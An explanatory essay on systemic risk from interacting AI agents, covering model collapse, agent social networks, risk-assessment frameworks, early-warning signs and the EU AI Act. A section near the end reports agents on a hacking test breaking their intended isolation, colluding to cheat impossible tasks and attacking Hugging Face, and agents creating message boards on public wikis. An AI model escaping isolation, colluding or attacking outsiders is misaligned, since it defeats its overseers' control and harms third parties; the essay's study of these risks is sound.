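In real grids, batteries and reserve power stations begin to cover a shortfall within seconds, so a synchronised response is dangerous only if it exceeds what they can supply. In the Fraunhofer scenario, a control centre also collects measurements from the whole grid and can start emergency procedures, but Darius and colleagues point out that false data could lead it to make a wrong decision and trigger a cascade.

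Operators can pause the electricity market, however. In June 2022, Australia's market operator suspended spot trading across the eastern and southern states for nine days. Power stations kept running because the operator told them how much to produce. Trading in electricity contracts can stop in much the same way as trading in shares, so the important distinction is within the electricity industry, between trading electricity and producing it.

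The closest a power grid can come to a trading pause is to cut off some customers so that the rest keep their electricity. This causes a smaller blackout to prevent a larger one. Restoring power after a complete collapse takes much longer than reopening an exchange, because many power stations need electricity to start and operators have to reconnect supply and demand in matching steps. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which AI agents did not cause, Spain's grid operator did not finish restoring its transmission network until about 4 a.m. the next day.

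Stopping a financial process can do harm too. Closing a bank stops withdrawals, but it also keeps customers from using their deposits to pay bills. Traders who expect a halt may also hurry to sell before it begins. A price crash is easiest to reverse if nobody goes bankrupt before prices recover, which is one reason the Flash Crash did less lasting damage than a bank run.

| | Financial markets and electricity trading | Physical power supply |
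|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Prices can collapse in minutes, while bank failures usually spread over days or longer | A large imbalance can cause disconnections within seconds |
| **Buffers** | Cash, bank capital and traders willing to buy, all of which can shrink when prices fall | Rotating generators, batteries and reserve power stations |
| **Ability to pause** | Exchanges and market operators can stop trading | Operators can only cut off customers or power stations |
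| **Reversibility** | Prices can recover and exchanges can cancel trades, but a failed bank rarely reopens | Power returns after hours or days, but nobody can undo an interrupted medical treatment |
| **Who bears the loss** | Mainly traders and investors, unless banks fail or high electricity prices reach customers | Everyone connected to the grid, including people who never traded |

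## What happens when AI agents learn from and react to each other's content?

AI agents affect one another through text when developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote, and when agents read and answer each other's posts. Text on the web can get worse for years before anyone notices.

Darius and colleagues illustrate the first of these with one stable and one unstable example. Language models sometimes produce false information. If people correct it before developers train the next models on it, the quality of the web can hold, which makes the loop stable (type IIa). If crawlers, which collect web pages, gather uncorrected text for training, both the web and the models may deteriorate (type IIb). Other researchers have studied the unstable case as "model collapse".

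### A model that learns from its own output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on a set of real articles. The model then wrote a continuation of each short block of text in the articles, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model learned from that dataset and wrote another, and so on for nine generations.

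Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had cut it from 115 to 34. Training on generated text alone raised it by 20 to 28 points. When each generation of models also received a random tenth of the original data, it rose only slightly.

One prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model continued writing about churches but mixed up the centuries. The ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

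Rare facts disappear first, because a finite sample can miss them. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a disease, and each model writes 1,000 sentences to train the next. The chance that none mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the disease is missing from the next model's training data, and no later model can recover it from theirs. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in a simple case without any real data, only one item remains if the loop runs long enough.

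### Replacing old data or keeping it

In the harsher version of that experiment, each generation's text replaced everything before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data on the internet accumulate instead. They trained small language models from scratch on short children's stories. Errors rose from one generation to the next when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

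The second group of models also had more data, which might have explained the result, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. Errors still rose, though more slowly. Models that generated images of faces were a partial exception, because their errors rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

This language test shows the value of keeping a fixed reference in the data. It doesn't show that human text is special, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories.

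To illustrate the difference, suppose people's true average height is 170 cm. The first model learns the average from a batch of real measurements, then generates a batch of the same size for the second model to learn from, and so on. Each batch adds a random error, typically 1 cm, written as e₁ for the first batch, e₂ for the second, and so on.

If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up in full, and model n is wrong by

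e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

As with the chain of ten agents described earlier, the typical size of this sum is √n cm.

If the batches accumulate, the second model averages the real batch, which is off by e₁, with the invented one, which is off by e₁ + e₂. Its error is e₁ + e₂/2. By the same reasoning, model n is wrong by

e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n

The typical size is now √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds √(π²/6), or about 1.28 cm. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same bound for linear regression, a standard way to fit a line to data.

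| What each model learns from | Typical error of model 1 | Model 10 | Model 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last batch | 1.00 cm | 3.16 cm | 10.00 cm |
| Only the last model's output, but more of it each time | 1.00 cm | 1.71 cm | 2.28 cm |
| All batches so far | 1.00 cm | 1.24 cm | 1.28 cm |
| Only the last batch, after people remove half the last model's error | 1.00 cm | 1.15 cm | 1.15 cm |

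In the last row, the stable half of the Fraunhofer pair, correction keeps the error bounded. But the error is also bounded in the third row, where nobody corrects anything. The unstable half is also less like a chain reaction than its label suggests, because no error in the first row makes an older error larger. Each generation passes on the errors it received and adds its own.

Accumulation works here because the errors are random. If every model instead adds 1 cm to the heights it generates, the error grows after the real batch by 1/2 cm, then 1/3 cm, then 1/4 cm, and so on. It reaches 1.9 cm by the tenth model and 4.2 cm by the hundredth. Keeping the old data slows the growth of a shared bias, but the error has no upper limit.

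### Why researchers still disagree

The dispute is partly about how to define model collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit. In one study of an image model, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

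Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that in a 2023 version of the OPT-125m experiment, the error rose, fell a little and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They consider total replacement unrealistic, because developers don't delete their old data, but they take the loss of rare material seriously. (Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so this is not a neutral verdict.)

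Researchers still disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports an objection that accumulation only delays it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) argues that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a middle position, that replacement and accumulation can have sharply different results but accumulation is safe only under certain mathematical conditions.

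Most of this research studies a single model that learns from its own output. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), Wu, Zhou and Su study several models that learn from one another. They find that the pattern of links between the models determines which ones collapse. A group of models collapses if its members learn only from each other, with no input from a source that never changes, such as a store of real data or a model that has stopped training. Every model that learns from that group, directly or through others, also collapses.

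In one example, three models learn only from each other and collapse. A fourth learns mostly from real data but also takes some output from one of the three, and it collapses too. In another example, five models all draw on stable sources and none collapses. But when the first model, which had been fixed, starts to learn from the second, all five collapse, even though one of them still receives real data.

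This result is unusually strong support for the idea that interaction structure determines the outcome, but it applies to the long run. Wu and colleagues count a model as collapsed if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. They also assume that every link always supplies at least a fixed share of the training data. A developer who filters out bad text or stops after a few generations could see much less damage.

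### A social network of simulated partisans

Agents can also influence each other without retraining, by reading one another's posts. Darius and colleagues warn that such agents may form echo chambers, groups that gather around certain information and work against other groups. Their main evidence is a simulation from *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) by Larooij and Törnberg.

Larooij and Törnberg gave 500 agents the personal profiles of respondents to an American election survey, including their party and interests. Most runs used the model GPT-4o-mini. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen agent could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another user. Three familiar problems appeared:

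- **Segregation:** about 92% of the links between followers and the people they followed stayed within one political side.
- **Unequal attention:** a tenth of the users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of reposts.
- **An advantage for extreme users:** more partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11 on average and close to zero in one of the five runs.

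Each agent in Larooij and Törnberg's network saw ten posts, and five of them were popular posts from agents it didn't follow. It is therefore not quite accurate to say, as they do, that the network had no recommendation algorithm. One of the six changes they tested removed this preference for popular posts.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Show the five outside posts by time, not popularity | The most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203, but segregation did not fall and extreme users gained influence |
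| Favour less popular posts | The largest following fell to 132, with no measurable effect on segregation |
| Show more posts from the other side | Little effect |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Links across the political divide rose from 8% to 13% and extreme users lost much of their advantage, but attention became slightly more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little effect on the network, though agents followed and reposted more |
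| Hide biographies | Little effect |

These were extreme versions of each change, so Larooij and Törnberg expect smaller effects on a real platform.

In the first row, unequal attention and segregation had different causes. Popular posts were more visible, and visible posts became more popular. Breaking this positive feedback loop made attention much more equal. Segregation persisted because it came from the agents' own choices about whom to follow.

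Those choices followed from the profiles, which gave the agents political identities before they met. The result therefore shows how language models imitate American partisans, not that AI agents divide into camps on their own. The simulation also measured who followed and reposted whom, but not whether the agents' opinions changed. Darius and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they describe AI-only echo chambers in conflict with each other.

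Platform design can still matter for other goals. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Meta, simulated 13,835 agents that read real posts from Twitter/X. Adding verified news, placing it higher in the feed, and attaching a celebrity's name to it each increased engagement with it, and placement had the largest effect. Adding news had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable study of people. These results are compatible with Larooij and Törnberg's findings, because getting users to click on news is easier than changing whom they follow.

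### What agents did on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. People set up agents and connect them to the site, where the agents post, comment and vote in topical communities.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts by AI agents and found that a few posts and agents attracted most of the activity, as on human sites. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in the simulated network.

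In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they were talking to, and that no lasting leaders emerged. Topics stayed varied, with no sign of an echo chamber. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that agents returned one another's comments 23 times less often than people do on human networks.

In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026), Ben Chaabane, Herath and Shrestha found that negative posts drew many more replies than others, but the replies were mostly neutral. That pattern is closer to a feedback loop that dampens anger than to one that amplifies it.

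*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used a month of data on 148,000 agents, found instead that agents responded strongly to social rewards and converged on the norms of their communities. The title of *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) suggests one way to reconcile the results. If agents join communities that already suit them, members will sound alike even without influencing each other.

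A longer study, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, did find some convergence. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments from nearly five months and analysed 30,076 regularly active agents. Each agent's output became less varied over time, and agents became slightly more similar to one another. Their writing also became slightly less like that of people on Reddit, a similar site for humans. Li and colleagues had looked only at the site's first weeks and at all posts together, so posts from newcomers may have hidden a gradual loss of variety among established agents.

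Some agents kept writing original posts. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. They found that the owners of these agents valued novelty, supplied unusual material from their own lives and changed it when the agent became repetitive. Other agents in the same communities also wrote more varied posts. The study can't show that the owners' efforts caused this, because inventive owners may prefer lively communities.

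People shaped much of what happened on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and reports that some people got around the site's checks to run spam campaigns. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that the posts that made the site famous, such as claims of consciousness and manifestos against humanity, came overwhelmingly from agents that showed strong signs of direct human prompting. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about what agents would do by themselves.

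### Harm that builds slowly

A decline in text quality, like growing polarisation, has no clear starting date. Even researchers with access to every generation of a model can disagree about whether it has collapsed. Average scores can also hide the loss. If one test question in 1,000 concerns a rare disease and a model loses all its information about that disease, its score falls by only 0.1 percentage points. Shumailov and colleagues warn that rare cases often matter most to marginalised groups.

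None of these studies measured harm to people who rely on the web or on the models. The training experiments used very small models, and the Moltbook studies counted words and replies. The studies show how quality or variety can decline, but not that the decline has damaged a larger system.

A slow decline also gives developers time to notice it and go back to an older model or dataset. Shumailov and colleagues expect companies that collected web text before AI output became common to have an advantage, because it is hard to tell later whether a person or an AI wrote a page.

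However, an archive can't replace new observations. Text from 2022 contains nothing about a disease that doctors first described in 2026. Models can learn about it only if somebody examines patients and writes down what they find, and the account enters the training data.

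## Can systemic risk be judged from a system's design before deployment?

When harm builds slowly, developers may have time to notice it and revert to an older version. A sudden failure such as a blackout leaves no such time, so someone has to judge the risk before deployment. Researchers disagree about what to examine first: the interaction structure, the agents' goals or the organisation that runs them.

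To see how much the starting point matters, suppose one company supplies purchasing agents to a million households. The agents all run on the same model, never exchange messages, and reorder food and medicine when supplies run low. Each household normally buys a pack of painkillers every four weeks, so together the agents buy 250,000 packs a week. After a news report of a possible shortage, every agent decides to keep one spare pack. Orders that week jump to 1.25 million and shops run out, which seems to confirm the report.

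### Starting from the interaction structure

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, put structure first. They propose an "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon", a boundary beyond which a group of interacting models becomes unstable even if each model remains aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intended. In their account, three things influence where the boundary lies:

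- **Interaction topology** is the pattern of communication and influence among the agents. Dense links spread errors quickly, while sparse links also slow down corrections.
- **Cognitive opacity** is how hard it is to follow the agents' reasoning and messages.
- **Objective divergence** is how far the agents' working goals drift apart.

They also suggest ways to measure these. "Contagion velocity" is the time an error takes to reach half the agents, and "misalignment diffusion" is the share of agents that adopt a risky behaviour. The "intent-opacity rate" is the share of outputs whose reasons nobody can reconstruct from the logs. "Goal drift" is the gap between the original objectives and the agents' behaviour after long interaction.

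Bisconti and colleagues have not measured the horizon. They call their framework conceptual and leave the experiments to later work. They give no formula for combining the measures and no value at which a system crosses the horizon.

Two later papers use their ideas but don't fill this gap. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) applies the horizon to trading agents, but only by argument. *Institutional AI* (2026) used simulated markets to test a remedy, rules that software enforces while the agents run. The rules reduced collusion more than a prompt prohibiting it did, but the experiment measured how firms divided up the market, not contagion velocity or goal drift.

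Like Hendricks, Bisconti and colleagues include the cause in their definition of the risk, counting only risks that arise from interaction. Their list starts with groups of two to five agents, so a "system" can be very small.

An assessor who applied this approach to the purchasing fleet would draw the links and estimate how fast an error could spread. A diagram of messages would show no links between households, but the definition of topology includes influence, so a careful assessor would add the shops' stock as an indirect link. Contagion velocity would still be misleading, because the news reaches every agent on the same morning without passing from one to another.

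The diagram would also look the same if the agents were buying a nonessential product instead of painkillers. An assessor could not calculate the size of the rush from Darius and colleagues' Agentology diagrams either.

### Starting from the agents' goals

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when the two driving models blocked the emergency vehicle. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

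The rush for painkillers is a conflict in this sense, although no agent is hostile. Each agent serves its own household, and keeping a spare pack is sensible for any one household. One possible remedy is to show the agents one another's orders. This could help them spread out their purchases if they shared a goal, but because they compete for the same stock, it might make them buy even sooner. An assessor can't tell from a diagram of the links which effect to expect.

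Hammond and colleagues also identify seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. The questions in the table apply these factors to the fleet.

| Risk factor | Question about the purchasing fleet |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Do sellers know things about their products that the agents can't check? |
| Network effects | Could an error in one large shop's stock list change what every household buys? |
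| Selection pressures | Will customers switch to whichever agent grabs scarce goods fastest? |
| Destabilising dynamics | Do empty shelves lead agents to order more? |
| Commitment and trust | Can agents promise to limit their purchases in a way that others can rely on? |
| Emergent agency | Can the fleet do things together that no single agent could, such as force a manufacturer to cut its prices? |
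| Multi-agent security | Could someone trigger a rush with a fake news report? |

An assessor using this list would probably find the danger but couldn't tell from the list how serious it is, because the factors have no weights or thresholds. Two careful assessors could agree on all seven answers and still disagree about whether the company should launch the fleet. Hammond and colleagues also say that the factors overlap and may be incomplete.

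### Starting from the organisation

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, covers systems in which one organisation controls all the agents. It describes six ways such a system can fail, including errors that cascade from agent to agent and agents that reinforce one another's mistakes. Most of its advice is about testing for these failures.

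The supplier of the purchasing agents could use all four main tools. It could simulate thousands of agents in a virtual market and vary their number. It could record their orders and reasoning, though an agent's explanation may not reflect how it reached a decision. It could compare the fleet with a baseline, such as how human shoppers respond to the same news. It could also use red teaming, deliberately trying to make the system fail, for example by planting a false report of a shortage.

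Reid and colleagues recommend moving through four stages: simple simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a small pilot with extra supervision, and full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage don't match those of the previous one, the organisation should find out why before it continues.

They also recommend checking for monoculture by asking whether the agents share a model, training data and prompts, and by measuring how much their answers differ. This check would reveal the fleet's main weakness, which does not appear in a diagram of messages. The trading experiments showed that agents on the same model can make the same mistake without copying one another.

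Reid and colleagues limit their advice to agents under one organisation's control, so it does not cover rival fleets or the shops' own pricing software. A pilot may also be too small to reveal the problem, because the shortage appears only at a scale that the pilot is designed to avoid. If 1,000 households in a pilot each bought a spare pack, the shops would sell 1,000 extra packs and hardly notice.

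### Why a clean test proves little

A simulated agent may behave differently from a deployed one. Reid and colleagues warn that changing the wording of a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. Short tests can miss habits that develop only as agents adapt to one another, and the extra supervision in a pilot can hide problems that appear once it is relaxed. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well simulations match real deployments.

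A simplification that suits one question can make a model unable to answer another. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models six sellers and a platform facing a single shopping agent that represents a whole population of consumers. This is a reasonable way to study how sellers and platforms might exploit such an agent, but it could not reproduce the rush for painkillers because the agent has no other buyers to compete with.

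Rare disasters are even harder to judge before deployment. Suppose the supplier simulates 1,000 independent weeks and sees no shortage. At a 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% a week. At that rate, the chance of at least one shortage in a year is about 14%.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor that is larger when the simulation is less realistic. But if the simulation produces no failures, the result is zero whatever the factor. They recognise that an absence of failures proves little, and recommend introducing faults to explore rare events. Introducing faults can show that a disaster is possible, but not how often to expect one.

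Kim and colleagues fitted their equation to the results of many configurations, and it then picked the best team structure for 87% of new ones. There is no comparable record of disasters caused by interacting agents.

Even a perfect simulation would need information that no single company has. The supplier knows its agents' instructions, each shop knows its stock, and a rival supplier knows how its fleet would react to the same news. These companies have commercial reasons not to share what they know.

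The agents also change after approval. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents in a mock online store and found that market shares for the same products differed greatly between models. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, cites evidence that updating a model can shift those shares substantially. A routine model update could therefore switch a million households to a different brand of painkiller, whose manufacturer might not have enough stock.

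### Links that nobody designed

An incident in July 2026 showed that the actual links between agents in a system can differ from those in its design. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and intended to keep them isolated from one another, so a diagram of the design would have shown no links between them. But about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

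The agents' tasks also mattered, because many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible and so shared an interest in finding a way to cheat. They reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. A hierarchy that nobody had designed also formed, and one agent issued about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended, so the incident doesn't show whether the group would have stopped if those runs had continued.

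*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an earlier case in which agents that OpenAI had assigned ordinary web searches created message boards on public websites. Outside researchers found 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (Machine, 2026). An assessor who judged the risk by the task alone would have had little reason to worry.

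Reconstructing such events is difficult even when one company runs every agent. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, but some of the agents' communication was missing. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). These records would gradually provide some of the missing data about rare failures.

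Neither incident endangered a large part of society. They are strong evidence that designers can be wrong about who can influence whom, but weak evidence about how often such mistakes lead to systemic harm.

Trading between agents has so far been more orderly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold belongings for the company's employees for a week. They closed 186 deals for 69 people, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Agents on the stronger of two models earned $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, and participants with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage. The harm was an unfair price rather than a runaway reaction, so a test for instability would not have found it.

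Purchasing agents are still too rare to cause many shortages. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments that Stripe processed over the same period a year earlier. Simpler pricing algorithms have been in use for longer, and Hammond and colleagues cite evidence of algorithmic collusion in the German petrol market and on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands.

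Some disruptions that involve AI do not come from interacting agents. In November 2026, outages hit American banks, airlines and online services. According to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), sources on Wall Street and at the National Security Agency told Congress that the cause was a rush of updates to protect systems against AI-assisted hacking. If that is right, many organisations overloaded their own systems because they were all responding to the same threat. An assessor who looked only for links between AI agents would have missed this danger.

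### Slower recovery as a warning

If systemic risk can't be judged from the design, operators can watch the running system for signs that it is becoming less stable. In 2009, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described several such signs in lakes, climates and other systems that can change abruptly. The best known is slower recovery from small disturbances.

The price rule from earlier shows why. Suppose a random disturbance with variance s² now hits the price in every round:

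x(t+1) = g·x(t) + disturbance

If g is between −1 and 1, the deviation x eventually varies around zero with variance s²/(1 − g²). The correlation between one round's deviation and the next, called autocorrelation, equals g. As g rises towards 1, deviations last longer and become larger on average, although the price is still technically stable.

| g | Rounds for a deviation to halve | Variance, if s² = 1 |
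|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3 |

This method has some experimental support. The ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake and reported in 2011 that warning signs had appeared more than a year before the lake's food web finished changing. For AI agents, Bisconti and colleagues list rising autocorrelation of errors along a chain of messages as a possible sign of cascading failure, but they have not tested it.

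The method works best when a system approaches its limit gradually. An update that makes every agent react more strongly could raise g from 0.5 to 1.2 overnight, with no period of slow recovery in between. Hidden thresholds cause a similar problem. The German solar panels did not react until the frequency reached 50.2 hertz, so smaller disturbances would not have revealed the danger.

A large shock can also overturn a system that recovers quickly from small ones. In the earlier naming model, someone who saw the population recover from a 5% switch would not have learned that a 60% switch would overturn it.

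When agents overreact, autocorrelation falls as the system becomes less stable, instead of rising. In the earlier price example, increasing the group from 55 agents to 99 moves g from −0.1 to −0.98. Recovery slows and variance grows, but autocorrelation falls towards −1, so an alarm set to detect a rise would not go off. False alarms are also possible, because larger outside disturbances increase variance too.

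Data may also be too scarce. With 100 rounds of observations, an estimate of g near 0.9 is typically off by about 0.04, so it is barely precise enough to distinguish 0.9 from 0.95. A power grid supplies 100 readings within seconds or minutes, but 100 weekly readings of shopping data would take nearly two years to collect.

Most importantly, quick recovery is not a sign of safety if the system recovers to a harmful state, as the colluding price algorithms did.

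### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a narrower sense than Darius and colleagues. Article 3 defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the companies that build on it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

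The definition allows for harm that spreads, and the Act's introductory text mentions a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. But the definition ties the risk to what a powerful model can do, not to how agents affect one another. If the fleet of agents ordering painkillers ran on a simple program that ordered a spare pack whenever the word "shortage" appeared in the news, the shelves would empty just as fast, but the risk would fall outside the definition.

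In July 2025, the European Commission published the accompanying Code of Practice, which helps providers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Code lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that providers should consider as possible sources of systemic risk. These are the three failure modes that Hammond and colleagues identify. But the Code doesn't include dangerous interaction among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

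The Act also places the duty on each model's provider. A provider can test how its own model behaves alongside others, but it may not know how many households a customer's fleet serves or what rival fleets would do in the same week. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as AI safety components in the electricity supply, also apply to one system at a time. If two companies each launched a purchasing fleet, both could meet their obligations without anyone testing the fleets together.
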